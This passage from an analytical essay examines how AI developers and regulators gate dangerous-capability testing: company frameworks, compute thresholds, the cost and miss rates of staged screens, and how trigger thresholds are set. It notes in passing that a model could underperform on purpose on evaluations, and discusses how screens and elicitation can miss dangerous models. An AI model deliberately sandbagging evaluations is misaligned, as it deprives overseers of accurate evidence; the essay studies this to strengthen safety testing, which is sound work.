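Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment of any notably more capable model, and Anthropic then had to make the case that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. Microsoft's framework likewise requires the deeper assessment for any model with frontier capabilities. Google's rule is strict for the first release of a new frontier model, but for updates, much depends on whether staff think the improvement undermines their earlier argument.

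OpenAI doesn't require further tests when a model is flagged. After reading the Capabilities Report, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't crossed one, or ask for a deep dive. The framework mentions the second option only for models that score below the indicative thresholds, which suggests that a flagged model must get either safeguards or more tests. But OpenAI describes these as steps the group "can" take, and it bases the finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The wording doesn't clearly prevent the group from clearing a flagged model immediately, for example if it thinks the test was faulty. Even when a model may be near the Critical threshold, OpenAI's highest, the group chooses when to request a deep dive.

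This discretion is risky only when a company uses it to clear a model without running the harder tests. If the company instead treats a flagged model as dangerous and installs the safeguards, it would mainly learn from those tests whether the safeguards were necessary. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed the designation based on further evaluations.

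In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that version 2 would give "clearer operational guidance". The critic ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought it clearly better than the first version but "underspecified", partly because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little. The rules for deep dives are similarly incomplete, since they list the kinds of evidence the group might ask for but not how much would be enough.

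Compulsory tests also achieve little if a bad result has no consequences. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI can't release a model with High capability until it has adequate safeguards. A model with Critical capability needs them even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Anthropic's earlier policies also committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. If he is right, an alarming finding no longer triggers an automatic pause, though the reports may still inform the company and the public.

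OpenAI has moved towards compulsory reviews since the Hugging Face break-in. It announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research in a sealed-off environment, use by OpenAI's staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage, whatever its benchmark scores. Unlike a staged battery, which adds tests only after a worrying result, this process holds back any model that has not been reviewed.

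### Who has the last word?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. The company's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and may reappoint them. The leadership can reject the group's recommendations or act without them, so the group can't delay a decision by withholding its advice. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so it would be hard to hide from employees a decision to ignore a warning sign.

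In the November post, OpenAI is less strict about the reviews it introduces, saying only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Someone below that group could presumably approve a step from research to internal use, which would be faster, but it is less clear who would be responsible for a mistake.

Google gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. It describes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for passing difficult cases upwards. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to consider feedback from inside and outside the company and share their decision with the board. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates approve the release. Under Magic's policy, a member of staff reports benchmark scores to the board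 every quarter.

All of these people work for the company that wants to release the model. There is a case for this, because whoever decides must be able to halt a launch and must know details that the company won't share. OpenAI will also bring in outside evaluators for deeper tests "when available and feasible". But harder testing is certain to take time and money now, while a missed danger may cause harm later or not at all. METR's template addresses this conflict by giving an outside organisation a share in the decision. None of the five companies gives outsiders that much power over the gate.

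### Training compute as a legal filter

Legislators may never see a company's test results, so they have mostly based their rules on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

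Training compute is commonly estimated as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is almost four times the EU threshold but well below California's.

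A European provider whose model passes the threshold must tell the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users, and the same duties then apply. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) explains how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. Companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply.

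Signatories make a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. At other points in the model's life, the Code has them run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Each company chooses the trigger points for these, which can depend on factors such as time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model, and justifies them in its safety framework. As in staged testing, if the results are worrying, the company is supposed to look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

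OpenAI's version is loose. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets European and Californian rules, says that the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, such as when it releases an updated model or has any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI uses the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards or has to update its report on the model.

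For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether the report needs an update. No update is needed if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception avoids paperwork on a model about to be surpassed. But people may keep using the old model after the new one arrives, and a company with frequent launches could invoke the exception repeatedly.

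The legal document also sets a lower threshold for harm than the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the legal document, OpenAI defines systemic risk to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Despite this difference, the legal document's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the framework's "High" capability threshold almost word for word.

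The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, which has become an important source of ability as models reason for longer.

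Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is easy to measure, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on purpose. Most small models are harmless, so this filter spares thousands of developers from rules they don't need.

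I see no problem with that reply for false alarms, since a large but harmless model only has to go through an assessment.

 

The harder objection is that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. The developer of a model below the threshold doesn't have to test it, and the Commission can designate the model only if someone has already noticed what it can do. Heim and Koessler's argument is weakest when compute is the only filter, because regulators then have no other way of finding such models.

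OpenAI's leaders call for shared safety standards across the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. They would base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit.

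Unlike training compute, which only counts operations, perplexity measures what a model has learned, so it would reflect better data and methods. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training compute misses those gains too. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check, whereas a regulator can at least estimate compute from a model's size and training data.

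### The rules side by side

The table gives Anthropic's 2024 rules, which version 3 has replaced, because they are the clearest example of a numerical gate.

| Rules | Which models are screened | What opens the gate | Are harder tests compulsory? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | A score that reaches an indicative threshold, or the advisory group's wish for more evidence | No | Chief executive or delegate, on the group's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
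| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Later versions of a model; new frontier models go straight to the full assessment | A material improvement that could undermine the earlier case for safety | Yes for a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk releases; for updates, if the gate opens | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic (2024) | New models, and existing ones as needed | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
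| Microsoft (2025) | Its most capable models | Frontier-level results on general benchmarks | Yes | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Magic (2024) | Its own coding models | 50% on LiveCodeBench, or a private threshold | Yes, but the company must first develop them | Company leadership, with quarterly reports to the board |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Worrying results from lighter evaluations at trigger points the company chooses | Full assessment before the model goes on the market; closer assessment later if results call for it | The company, under the Commission's supervision |

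## How much does gating save, and how many more misses does it cause?

A gate saves the cost of a follow-up test every time it clears a model, but some of the models it clears will be dangerous. Whether gating is worthwhile depends on what the tests cost, how often they are wrong and how many models have the dangerous capability. Developers publish few of these numbers, but the arithmetic is simple enough that an invented example can show which ones matter most.

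### The formulas

Take a battery with one screen and one follow-up test. Let *C*₁ be the cost of the screen, *C*₂ the cost of the follow-up test and *q* the share of models that the screen flags. Since only flagged models take the follow-up test, the expected cost per model is

*C*₁ + *q* · *C*₂

The share *q* includes both dangerous models and false alarms. Let *p* be the *base rate*, meaning the share of all models that have the capability, and let *Se*₁ and *Sp*₁ be the screen's sensitivity and specificity. Then

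*q* = *p* · *Se*₁ + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *Sp*₁)

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same expression for patients who take a second test only after testing positive on the first. They count tests rather than money, and every patient takes the first test, so staging can save at most half of the total. An AI developer can save a much larger share of its spending because its follow-up tests cost far more than its screens.

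The battery catches a dangerous model only if both tests flag it. If *Se*₂ is the follow-up test's sensitivity and the two tests make their errors independently, the battery's sensitivity is

*Se* = *Se*₁ · *Se*₂

Independence here means that knowing which dangerous models the screen missed would not help predict which ones the follow-up test would miss. The gate causes *p* · *Se*₂ · (1 − *Se*₁) additional misses per model tested. These are the dangerous models that the follow-up test would have caught if the screen had flagged them.

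### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of models have a dangerous capability. The screen costs 1 unit per model and flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. The follow-up test costs 50 units per model and detects 95% of the dangerous models it is used on. Out of 1,000 models, the screen flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so 235 go on to the follow-up test. Screening costs 1,000 units and the follow-up tests cost 11,750, which averages 12.75 units per model. Giving every model the follow-up test without screening would cost 50 units per model.

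Without the gate, the follow-up test would catch 47.5 of the 50 dangerous models on average. With the gate it catches 42.75, so sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.855. Over 1,000 models, the gate saves 37,250 units and causes 4.75 additional misses. That is about 7,840 units per additional miss, or the price of 157 follow-up tests. Gating pays only if a miss costs less than that. In symbols, the break-even cost of a miss is

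(*C*₂ − *C*₁ − *q* · *C*₂) / (*p* · *Se*₂ · (1 − *Se*₁))

The developer pays for the tests, but most of the harm from a missed model would fall on other people. If the developer counted only its own losses when weighing the savings from gating against the extra misses, it would underestimate the harm from a miss and clear too many models without a follow-up test.

The gate also reduces false alarms from follow-up tests, because fewer harmless models take them. The break-even figure doesn't include this benefit. If the follow-up test had a specificity of 0.9, running it on all 950 harmless models would wrongly classify 95 of them as dangerous. With the gate, that number would fall to 19. A developer that cares a lot about avoiding needless safeguards and delays could reasonably accept a somewhat higher rate of misses in exchange.

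The argument for gating is much stronger when a developer has a fixed budget. With 12,750 units, it could screen all 1,000 models and catch about 43 of the dangerous ones. If it spent the same budget on follow-up tests for randomly chosen models, it could test 255 and catch about 12. The extra misses count against gating only if the developer could afford to test all or nearly all of the models.

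### Making the screen more cautious

The developer could lower the trigger threshold so that the screen flags more models. Suppose this raises the screen's sensitivity to 0.99 and cuts its specificity to 0.5. The screen then flags about half of all models, and the cost rises to 27.2 units per model. But gating now causes only about one additional miss per 2,000 models, and the break-even cost of a miss rises to about 959 follow-up tests.

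Both break-even figures compare a gate with no gate, so they can't be used to choose between two gates. Lowering the threshold uses about 14.5 more units per model and prevents 4.3 misses per 1,000 models, which is equivalent to 68 follow-up tests for each miss prevented. A developer that considers a miss as bad as running 100 follow-up tests would do better with the original gate than with testing everything, but should still lower the threshold because 68 is less than 100.

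The developer could also improve the screen itself. Suppose that spending five times as much on it, for better prompts and more attempts at each task, raised its sensitivity to 0.98 and left its specificity at 0.8. The cost per model would rise only to 16.95 units, because screening is the cheapest part of the battery and a small share of the total. Each miss prevented would cost about as much as 22 follow-up tests, a third of what it costs to prevent one by lowering the threshold. These figures depend on the assumed gain in sensitivity, which is a guess.

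### When more models are dangerous

Suppose that models improve until half of them have the capability, while the screen stays exactly as it was. Of 1,000 models, 500 are now dangerous and the screen misses 50 of them. It correctly clears 400 harmless models, so 50 of the 450 unflagged models, or 11%, are dangerous. When the base rate was 5%, the figure was 5 in 765, or 0.65%. In general, the chance that an unflagged model has the capability is

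*p* · (1 − *Se*₁) / (*p* · (1 − *Se*₁) + (1 − *p*) · *Sp*₁)

The gate also causes ten times as many additional misses as before, and it saves less because it sends more than half of the models to follow-up testing. Gating is now worthwhile only if one miss matters less than about nine follow-up tests, down from 157.

| Situation | Cost per model | Sensitivity of the battery | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | Break-even cost of a miss, in follow-up tests |
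|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up test for every model | 50 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Original screen | 12.75 | 0.855 | 0.65% | 157 |
| Lower trigger threshold | 27.2 | 0.94 | 0.11% | 959 |
| Better screen at five times the price | 16.95 | 0.93 | 0.13% | 696 |
| Original screen, half of all models dangerous | 28.5 | 0.855 | 11% | 9 |

So a company can't just reuse last year's gate and the reasoning behind it, even if nothing is wrong with the test. It may also need different gates for different models. Google sends new frontier models straight to a full assessment and screens only later versions. That rule makes sense on this arithmetic if new frontier models are the most likely to have the capability.

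The 11% figure is probably too high for real models. The calculation treats each model as either dangerous or not, but abilities grow by degrees. If half of all models had passed the capability threshold, many would be well beyond it, and a screen would flag those more easily than models that had just reached it.

For the same reason, a developer may get a second chance. If it misses a capability in one model, it may notice it in a more capable successor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this. They place danger on a single scale and assume a detection rate *r*(*u*) for each level of danger *u*. If *y*\* is the capability threshold and *y* the level that models have actually reached, the chance that testers have still not noticed the crossing is

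exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

In one scenario from Bova and colleagues, the danger threshold is at level 5 and models eventually reach level 10. If the detection rate is the same at every level, the chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold is just under 0.1. If testing becomes much thinner above level 6, the chance rises to 0.4. A detection rate of 0.5 that drops to 0.1 above level 6 reproduces these results, since exp(−2.5) is 0.08 and exp(−0.9) is 0.41. The numbers are purely illustrative, but a gate can easily cause this kind of thin testing, because the tests that detect higher levels of danger are usually the expensive ones behind it.

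### What the tests really cost

Running an existing benchmark is generally cheap, though prices vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks by nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark. Doing every run eight times to get reliable results would raise the total to about $320,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists runs that cost less than a dollar, a run of the general assistant benchmark GAIA at $2,829, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers.

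Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, but tests of dangerous skills can be just as cheap. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at its cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500.

Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. UK AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A screen that kept a low token limit to save a few thousand dollars could miss such a model.

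Researchers have tried to reduce the computation that benchmarks need, with mixed results. Flash-HELM gives every model a small evaluation and runs larger ones only on the top candidates. It is based on a finding that testers could cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. For tests in which a model works through a long task, Hugging Face puts the achievable reduction at only 2 to 3.5 times. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts the outcome of such a task before the model has finished and stops the run. On three benchmarks, the method kept success rates and rankings close to the originals. That is accurate enough for a leaderboard, but a screen for danger needs to catch the unusual model that succeeds late, and a prediction learned from earlier models could easily stop that model's run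 too soon.

Building a benchmark costs far more than running it. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. If one developer had paid for LAB-Bench and used it on 20 models, the cost would have been $145,000 per model. A developer can avoid most of this cost by using a public benchmark, unless it needs its own secret questions.

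The laboratory trial that the research group Active Site ran with 153 novices in 2025 cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench. It also took eight weeks of laboratory work and the full attention of four people for more than a year. METR regards the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Time is also an obstacle. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release.

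Expert red teaming falls in between. Hiring five virologists for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost the imagined company $60,000, or 50 times as much as a $1,200 screen, the same ratio as in the worked example. The break-even cost of a miss would then be about $9.4 million. OpenAI's legal framework counts $1 billion of damage from a single incident as a systemic risk. If safeguards would have prevented such an incident, a 1% chance of it has an expected cost of $10 million. That is above the break-even cost, so the company should not use this gate for a model with that potential. It could still use the lower trigger threshold, which breaks even at about $58 million.

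For a follow-up test that cost $1.9 million per model, the original gate would break even at about $306 million. This figure is misleading because it makes gating look far more attractive for uplift trials than for red teaming, even though most of a trial's costs are fixed. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the volunteers are there, so excluding one model from a trial that is going ahead anyway saves little. The formula *C*₁ + *q* · *C*₂ therefore describes uplift trials poorly, though it describes red teaming well because each flagged model there takes another two weeks of work.

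Like the Frontier Model Forum, METR favours periodic trials, and it suggests about two a year. A company could wait for the next trial only if it could tighten its safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk were tolerable. It can't tighten safeguards on a model whose weights anyone can download.

The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate than the cost of a test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But that doubling concerns AI in general, and a developer needs to know how much one missed model would add to the risk. If a dozen other models already gave the same help, it might add very little. A miss probably does the most harm when the model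 is well ahead of everything else on the market, so a developer should be least willing to rely on a gate for its most advanced model.

### When two tests make the same mistakes

Real tests often fail on the same models. A weak set of tools could hold a model back in both the screen and the follow-up test, for example. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, the formula for two tests in series has an extra term for this:

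*Se* = *Se*₁ · *Se*₂ + *cov*

Here *cov* is the covariance of the two tests' results among infected animals, which is positive when the tests tend to agree. According to Böttcher and colleagues, the combined sensitivity can't be higher than that of the weaker test or lower than *Se*₁ + *Se*₂ − 1, whatever the pattern of errors. In the worked example, it must lie between 0.85 and 0.90, and it would be 0.855 if the tests' errors were independent.

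The gate looks slightly better when the screen and the follow-up test tend to miss the same dangerous models. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people with a positive first result and less sensitive among those with a negative one. In the extreme case, the screen misses every dangerous model that the follow-up test would miss. The follow-up test then catches all of the dangerous models the screen flags, but would catch only half of those it doesn't. The gate causes 2.5 additional misses per 1,000 models, down from 4.75, and the break-even cost of a miss rises to that of 298 follow-up tests. These figures improve only because the follow-up test would catch fewer of the dangerous models the screen misses, and the models that both tests miss are released to the public with or without the gate.

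Adding a second screen helps less when it tends to miss the same dangerous models as the first. METR's template relies on multiple screens, and a high score on any one of its benchmarks is enough to start the harder tests. If two screens each had a sensitivity of 0.9 and made independent errors, together they would flag 99% of dangerous models, but only 90% if they always missed the same ones.

For example, doctors in England use a stool test called FIT to decide which patients need a colonoscopy, a much more expensive and unpleasant examination for bowel cancer. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken FIT twice. The first test was positive for nine of the ten patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it. Used as a gate, it would have sent 138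 patients, about one in ten, for a colonoscopy and missed one cancer.

Repeating the test would not have caught that cancer, because the patient tested negative again the second time. Sending everyone with at least one positive result for a colonoscopy would have added 48 people without finding any more cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, sensitivity would have risen from 0.90 to 0.99. With only ten cancers in the data, the true sensitivity of a single test could be much higher or lower than 0.90, but the same test would plausibly miss a non-bleeding tumour twice.

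Using two tests in series can also make a count of cases too low. In 2020, researchers in Norrbotten in northern Sweden tested 425 people for coronavirus antibodies and counted the 1.9% who were positive on two different tests as having been infected. After correcting for the tests' errors, Böttcher and colleagues estimate 2.5%, so the count was about a quarter too low. A developer that estimated its base rate of dangerous models from those its battery had confirmed would probably also get too low a figure, and would then trust its unflagged models too much.

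### Adding more gates

Sensitivity falls further with every gate before the hardest test. If three screens each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and make independent errors, only 0.9³, or about 73%, of dangerous models reach the final test. If that test has a sensitivity of 0.95, the whole battery catches about 69%. The share reaching the final test could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how far the screens' errors overlap. A company may have three gates without thinking of them as gates. For example, it might exempt small models, skip those that score well below the frontier on general benchmarks, and then screen the rest with virology questions.

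Some computer vision systems have far more stages and still work well. The face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced in 2001 examines a huge number of small windows in a photograph, nearly all of which contain no face. Its first stage checks two simple features, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks, and discards a large share of the windows. Each later stage is more demanding. The complete detector has 38 stages and about 6,000 features, but it computes an average of only about ten features per window.

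Viola and Jones could use so many stages because they made each one extremely sensitive. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces together keep about 90%. If each stage also lets through 30% of the windows without a face, about six in a million of those pass all ten. Early stages can let through many windows without a face as long as they almost never reject a face. For an AI developer, this would mean setting early trigger thresholds very low and accepting many false alarms, as in the example with a sensitivity of 0.99.

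Viola and Jones also worked under much easier conditions than AI developers do. Few of the windows contain faces. The windows overlap, so the detector may find a face in one window after missing it in another, and missing a face in a holiday photograph does no harm. Most importantly, Viola and Jones had thousands of pictures of faces on which to check how many each stage rejected. Nobody has thousands of AI models known to be dangerous, so a developer that claims a sensitivity of 0.99 for its screen has very little to check that figure against.

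## How is the trigger threshold for the first stage set?

Developers first estimate the *danger level*, which is the score a model would get on the screen if it had just reached the capability threshold. They then set the trigger some way below it. Under METR's template, companies publish both numbers, and the gap between them is the safety buffer. The "hazardous capability indicators" are a company's best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The "early warning thresholds" are scores below which the company is confident that a model isn't dangerous yet.

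### Why a low score can count as evidence

A model that can't find weaknesses in software probably can't help anyone break into a power company's computers. Most screens rely on reasoning of this kind, which needs four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires the tested task.
2. A model that scores below the trigger threshold can't do the task well enough to matter.
3. A determined attacker couldn't get a much better performance from the model than the testers did.
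4. Neither new models nor new ways of using old ones will close the gap before the next test.

If all four hold, a model that stays below the trigger very likely lacks the dangerous ability. METR's two conditions for strong evidence are that the task is a prerequisite and that the model robustly can't do it. These cover everything except the passage of time.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template starts from the easiest route to serious harm, because a model that is no help with an easy attack is unlikely to help much with a hard one. In the main example, a technical person with no security training uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Testers give the model one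 set of capture-the-flag challenges on finding weaknesses and another on exploiting them. The argument fails if an attacker could get around either step, so a company has to show that the tasks are close to what the attack demands.

A low score may not show inability. A model that gets 40% on ProtocolQA can plainly do some of the work, so the company needs a reason to think that 40% is too low to be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues look for such a reason by testing whether the model can raise a non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. They warn that adding up scores can still hide a danger, because a model's skills may be more useful in combination than separately.

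Goemans and colleagues propose that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Less effort may be enough when the attacker of concern is unsophisticated. But a government might train a stolen model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, which no tester could imitate. For such cases, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a lower, more conservative threshold to partly make up for the elicitation that testers couldn't do.

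One approach treats each claim in a safety case as simply true or false, though later versions could attach probabilities. Suppose a company's argument has four premises, and it is 95% sure of each one, given the ones before it. It should then be only about 81% sure that the whole argument works, which is less than it might have guessed from looking at the premises one at a time. The other 19% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the model is dangerous, since a bad argument can be made for a harmless model.

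### Where the number comes from

Human scores are the most intuitive basis for the threshold. METR's template puts the trigger "significantly below" expert scores but doesn't specify how far below. Goemans and colleagues would also use scores from less skilled people. If the worry is that a model could raise non-experts to the level of apprentices, the company needs to know how both groups score with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 35%. The danger level is then around 35%, however well experts do. But human scores are slow and expensive to collect. Even METR, in its January 2026 set of software tasks, had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others.

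Using an older model to set the trigger takes far fewer resources. If a company has good evidence that a particular model was harmless, it can set the trigger at or below that model's score. But the choice of model matters a lot. On SimpleQA's factual questions, o1-mini, a small OpenAI model built for reasoning, scored only 7.6%, far below GPT-4o. Judged by that test alone, o1-mini would have seemed very weak. METR's template avoids this problem by requiring a model to stay below the trigger on every test.

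An older model's score also shows only that one level of ability was safe, not where danger begins. If a company trusts that GPT-4o is harmless and fears any model at expert level, it knows only that danger probably begins somewhere between their ProtocolQA scores of 57.4% and 79%, which is a wide range.

Threat simulations could narrow the estimate of the danger level. Suppose that three models with screening scores of 35%, 50% and 65% have been through uplift trials, and that volunteers did clearly better only with the third. The danger level would then be between 50% and 65%, and a cautious company would set the threshold at 50%. Goemans and colleagues consider this kind of experiment the ideal way to calibrate a score because it shows what people can actually do, but they caution that volunteers don't have an attacker's motives or practical difficulties. Very few trials have been run,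 and small ones can miss a real effect.

The remaining option is expert judgement, which is sometimes the only one available for a new kind of danger. Experts can estimate how a given type of attacker would do on the tasks, or what score would worry them, and the company adds a margin in case the experts are wrong. Goemans and colleagues suggest checking how well people can predict a model's results under untested conditions. They also point out that evaluators under commercial pressure have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and recommend that outsiders validate the choice.

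Trial results deserve the most weight when a company has them, because the other three methods are all guesses about what a trial would find. But a company that waited for trial results would have no trigger for most dangers, so it will have to base its first threshold on human scores and older models and revise it later.

### How much room to leave

The safety buffer has to cover two kinds of improvement between tests. The company will train better models, and people will find better ways to use existing models.

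Retest rules limit how much a model's effective compute can grow, and how much time can pass, before it is tested again. METR's template and Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, set these limits at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes applying the fourfold limit even to models still in training. If effective compute grew twelvefold in a year, it would quadruple in six to seven months, so both limits would be reached at about the same time.

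A fourfold increase in compute doesn't always improve a model's abilities by the same amount. Under METR's template, companies therefore work out *scaling laws*, which are curves that relate a model's scores to the compute used to train it, and use them to forecast when a model will reach the trigger. Once a company is in the stricter part of the template, it must also write a safety case before training a larger version of a leading model. The safety case must argue that the larger version won't pass a capability threshold without the safeguards it needs.

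Time horizons make the buffer easy to calculate, because they have grown roughly exponentially. Suppose that experts put the danger level at a horizon of 10 hours, meaning that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. Horizons double every four months, and the company tests every six months. Between tests there is time for one and a half doublings, so models improve by a factor of 2.8. The company also thinks that outsiders with better tools could stretch a model's horizon by a factor of 1.5. Together these make 4.2, and the trigger belongs at 10 ÷ 4.2, or about 2.4 hours. That is 24% of the danger level. In general,

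*T* = *D* / (*E* · 2ⁿ)

where *T* is the trigger threshold, *D* the danger level, *E* the margin for elicitation and *n* the number of doublings between tests.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The elicitation margin is 1.5 throughout the table.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger with tests every six months | Trigger with tests every three months |
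|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.9-fold | 35% of danger level | 48% |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 25% | 41% |
| 4 months (the example) | 2.8-fold | 24% | 40% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 4.1-fold | 16% | 33% |

Testing twice as often can largely offset a faster rate. At the fastest rate in the table, a company that tests every three months can use almost the same trigger as one that tests every six months at the slowest rate.

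It isn't clear which of METR's figures a developer should use. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, which would put the trigger between 20% and 30% of the danger level. It gives no range for the 89-day figure, which is based on fewer models. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which would put the trigger at 21%. The new set has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. Switching to it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. A dashboard by Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, so the longer trend has barely changed.

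Forecasters have disagreed about how fast time horizons will grow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, found that forecasts made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The older trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

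Since a miss is worse than a false alarm, a company should probably use the shorter doubling time until the evidence is better.

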